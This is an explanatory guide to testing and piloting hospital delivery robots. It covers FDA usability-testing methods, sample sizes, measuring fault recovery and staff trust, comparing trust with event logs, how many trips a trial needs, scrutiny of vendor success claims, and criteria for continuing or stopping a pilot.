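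Testers should use dummy samples, leave the safety sensors alone and keep someone within reach of the emergency stop.

### A method from medical device testing

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a suitable method for manufacturers to show that people can use a device without making dangerous mistakes. It is not binding, and manufacturers may use another method that satisfies the law. The FDA's binding Quality Management System Regulation requires manufacturers of certain finished devices to validate their designs, as officials explained at a briefing on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). This newer guidance only recommends what evidence to submit.

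These rules do not cover a delivery robot that is not a medical device. The hospital can still use the method, but it has to write into the contract any test it wants the manufacturer to pass. The FDA revised its 2016 guidance in August 2026, though the consultancy Research Collective reports that the overall process is largely unchanged.

The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. For a delivery robot, I would count day nurses, night nurses and porters separately. Night nurses have the same training as day nurses, but they may have nobody to call for help. A hospital with only four engineers can test all four.

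Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If one nurse in five would make a particular mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If only one in 20 would, the test will miss it nearly half the time.

The FDA advises against using the manufacturer's employees as test participants, and a hospital should also leave out staff who championed the robot. Participants should get the same training as real users, then a break of an hour to a day or more before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. Agency nurses who would normally get no training should get none before the test.

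Tests should reproduce the ward's normal conditions, including any dim light, alarms and other work. Participants should not have to think aloud, because this changes how they behave. They may phone a help line if they would have one in practice, but whoever answers should be outside the room and should not guide them through the test. A hospital should run some trials at night using the vendor's real number, which also shows whether anyone answers.

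### What to measure

Before the test, the hospital should define success for each fault. It should then score whether staff identify the cause separately from whether they choose the right remedy, as Das and colleagues did. A nurse who carries the sample to the laboratory without knowing why the robot stopped has chosen the right remedy, and the patient is no worse off. But if she reports the wrong fault, the engineer will look in the wrong place first. Testers should ask her about the cause after she has finished, because asking earlier would prompt her to look for one.

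Tests should measure both the time until the sample reaches the laboratory and the time until the robot is back in service. The results must also include people who never succeed. Suppose nine of 15 nurses get the robot going in four minutes on average and the other six give up after ten. An average of four minutes would leave out the 40% who failed, so the hospital should report the share who succeeded within the time limit.

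Unsafe actions include reaching into the box of a robot that could drive off, wedging a fire door open and using someone else's login. Observers should record each one, even if it caused no harm, and find out why the person did it. A call for help may be the right response, so they should record whether it was necessary and how long it took to get an answer. A message that reduces calls by encouraging people to guess would make things worse.

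Hospitals can measure workload with a short questionnaire based on the NASA Task Load Index. Warmbein and Sehn (2025) adapted it for a Munich ward with six questions on interruptions, complexity, stress, performance, effort and frustration, each scored out of 20. The median stress score was 5 on shifts with service staff and 2 on shifts without them. The service staff probably did not cause the difference, because they worked on weekdays, when patients arrived and left. Hospitals should therefore compare shifts with and without a robot on the same day of the week.

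A robot can meet a pass mark and still have a dangerous design. Slides from the National Academies give the example of a target that 90% of new users should program an infusion pump in under five minutes. According to the slides, the FDA does not accept such targets for product approval, and manufacturers claimed to have exceeded them without explaining the risk from the remaining failures. A hospital can still use a pass mark to choose between robots if it also investigates every unsafe action.

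Comparing two explanations takes more people than finding problems in one. Suppose the old message leads 60% of nurses to the right remedy and a new one leads 80%. With 15 nurses in each group, the expected result would be 9 correct with the old message and 12 with the new one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 80 nurses per group.

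Few hospitals can spare 160 nurses. It is more practical to give each nurse several faults, half with one message and half with the other, and to vary which message goes with which fault and which message comes first. Each nurse's results with the two messages can then be compared. Thirty nurses with six faults each provide 180 attempts, but these give less information than 180 attempts by different people because a nurse who handles one fault well will probably handle others well.

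### Betting on the robot

Staff who can fix a robot may still misjudge how often it works. Perceived reliability is a person's belief that the robot will succeed at its task. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it by having people bet money.

The researchers analysed data from 326 people who watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and lost the $2 if their choice failed. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores run from −5 to +5.

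Each person saw one of 11 videos, then two more in which the robot succeeded. Five of the 11 showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed only a success. The failures were a slip (the robot had the right plan but fumbled it), a lapse (it froze) and three mistakes (it did the wrong task smoothly). The table shows how the average score changed after the first video.

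| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Seeing a success clearly helped. Scores fell by 1.64 on average after a failure alone and rose by 1.12 when the video included a success. Among people who saw only a success, they rose by 1.31. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weaker. The p-value for that comparison was 0.034, but correcting for the three tests raised it to 0.068, above the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

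The flask mistake did not harm the robot's reputation, partly because 42% of the people who saw it thought the robot had succeeded. If the pattern holds, hospital staff might keep their confidence in a delivery robot that smoothly takes a box to the wrong ward but lose confidence in one that freezes at a lift, even if the misplaced box is worse for the patient.

After the two further successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Violette and colleagues conclude that success restores perceived reliability without an apology or explanation. However, people whose first video showed only a failure still ended with a lower average score (3.88) than the rest (4.58). The others had also seen one more success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

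People can regain confidence in a robot even if no one has corrected its fault. After the robot succeeded twice, one participant wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved." But a robot that fails one time in five would still succeed twice in a row 64% of the time. The participants watched short videos at home and could not intervene, so nurses who have to free the robot themselves may be less forgiving.

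### Comparing trust with the record

A bet against a coin shows only whether someone thinks the robot succeeds more than half the time. A hospital robot should do far better than that, so the hospital should offer staff a choice between the robot and lotteries with different odds. If nurses prefer the robot to a lottery that wins 70% of the time but prefer a 90% lottery to the robot, they think it succeeds about 80% of the time. The hospital can then compare this with the event log:

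**Trust gap = perceived success rate − recorded success rate**

Suppose the log shows that the robot completed 392 of 400 linen deliveries (98%) without help. The nurses' estimate of 80% is 18 percentage points too low, and they are probably carrying linen that the robot could take. For blood samples that go by Lift 2, they estimate 95%, but the robot completed only 176 of 200 deliveries (88%) without help. They trust the robot too much with these samples, and staff will have to help with about one urgent delivery in eight.

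The recorded rate is also uncertain. With 200 deliveries, the true rate for blood could be from 83% to 92%, so a staff estimate of 90% would not show misplaced trust. Staff also need to use the same definition of success as the log. If staff trust the robot too little, showing them the record may be enough, but if they trust it too much, the hospital should restrict the robot to jobs it does well until someone has fixed the lift link.

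Staff also show how much they trust the robot by the jobs they give it. Nurses at Good Samaritan, for example, sent sweets by robot but would not send blood.

### How many trips are enough

A robot can pass a short trial by luck. If it fails on a share p of its trips and the trips are independent, its chance of completing n trips without a failure is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

A robot that fails on 1% of trips has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure, so it takes about 300 perfect trips to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, after n perfect trips, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

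The hospital can allow one failure in the trial, but it then needs more trips to reach the same conclusion. It needs 473 trips if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. It should decide how many failures to allow before the trial starts, because extending the trial after every failure gives an unreliable robot extra chances to pass.

Trips are rarely fully independent, because one lift breakdown can stop 20 deliveries in an afternoon. A week without a breakdown also provides little evidence of how the robot handles one. The trial should therefore cover different lifts, night shifts and weekends, even if this takes longer.

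Vendors' success rates need the same scrutiny. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) reports a delivery success rate of 99.8% at 50 deliveries a day in a 2025 pilot at St. Anthony's Hospital. If the vendor's own figure is accurate, one delivery failed every ten days on average, which would be very good.

But the press release doesn't define success. Suppose the robot got stuck on another 5% of deliveries but completed them after staff freed it. If those counted as successes, the rate would still be 99.8%, but staff would deal with 26 problems every ten days instead of one. The release also omits the total number of deliveries. Even with no failures, it would take about 1,500 trips, or 30 days at this pace, to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.2%.

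Researchers can also be inconsistent about whether a run that needed help counts as a success. In Madrid, Dei and colleagues had to guide HOSBOT by hand to finish one of 20 navigation tests, and they counted it as a failure. In Utrecht they counted all 15 runs as successes, although two needed commands typed into a terminal. Across their three hospitals, the robot succeeded in 49 of 52 runs (94%) by their count, but in 47 (90%) if the two Utrecht runs that needed help count as failures. A buyer should ask separately how many deliveries were completed without help, how many were completed with help, and how many never arrived.

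### Simulated wards and live pilots

Simulated trials let a hospital test rare faults without risk to patients, but many include none. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert had 30 current and former nursing staff try a robot in a mock ward in Berlin. The staff worked in pairs, taking turns as nurse and patient, while the robot delivered messages, small items and drinks. The scripts included a misunderstanding, a refused drink, and patients using a walker and a wheelchair, but no breakdown.

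The median usability score of 20 out of 21 is evidence that the robot is easy to use when it works, but not that nurses could get it working again after a fault. Friese and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may like technology more than most nurses do and that a laboratory reproduces only part of everyday nursing. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes and began with training, so participants used the robot while the training was still fresh.

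A live pilot includes real interruptions and patients, but the presence of the vendor's staff may mask faults. In Munich, Warmbein and Sehn spent seven months studying a patient app and a delivery robot that was originally a hotel minibar. For most of the robot's time on the ward, the manufacturer's operators were present whenever it ran. In the last month it worked alone, but the operators still stood by for emergencies.

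The researchers found no direct effect on stress or walking distance. They took no measurements during night shifts. They also did not report how often the operators stepped in, so readers cannot tell what would have happened without the operators. The ward was also unusually calm, with stable patients, few visitors and a robot that stayed in one corridor.

HOSBOT's pilots fell between a simulation and everyday service. In Łódź, the robot drove through a part of the emergency department without patients, while researchers acted as staff and patients and sometimes got in its way. The Utrecht trial had real logistics workers and heavy traffic but lasted only two weeks.

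Live pilots may also be too short for rare faults to occur. A fault that affects one trip in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 trips. The best plan is for staff to practise with injected faults in a simulated ward, and for the hospital then to run a live pilot with a few unannounced faults and dummy loads. In its last weeks, the pilot should run without the vendor's staff on site, including at night.

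### Continuing, changing or stopping

A hospital should agree on its limits before the pilot, while nobody has a success to defend. The table gives signals for each decision.

| Measure | Continue | Change something | Suspend or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | The robot saves time after counting all troubleshooting | The hospital saves time but one ward loses it | Losses persist after changes |
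| Stoppages | Within the limit on every shift | Concentrated at one lift, ward or time of day | Still above the limit after repairs |
| Injected faults | Day and night staff choose the right remedy | Night staff do worse, or a message misleads people | Nobody on a shift can get the load out |
| Safety | No unsafe actions | An unsafe action that a new design can prevent | Serious harm, or a serious hazard without a fix |
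| Use | Staff give the robot suitable jobs | Use is falling, or trust does not match the record | Staff have gone back to carrying almost everything |

A hospital should stop using a robot the same day it finds a serious hazard, but a single day with many stoppages may be due to chance. If a robot makes 200 trips a day and normally stops on 5% of them, the hospital should expect an average of ten stoppages a day. It will see 14 or more about one day in eight even if nothing has changed. Twenty or more would justify an investigation, because that would happen by chance only about once a year.

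When a change is needed, the FDA guidance ranks a safer design above added safeguards, and safeguards above warnings or training. If nurses keep reaching into the box while the robot could drive off, a lock that keeps the wheels still while the lid is open is better than a warning sticker. The guidance also requires new evidence that any extra training or better instructions work. The hospital should therefore repeat the relevant trials after each change, and after a software update or a new lift controller.

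The contract should let the hospital return the robot without penalty if the robot fails to meet the agreed limits. The hospital should keep the event log after returning it.
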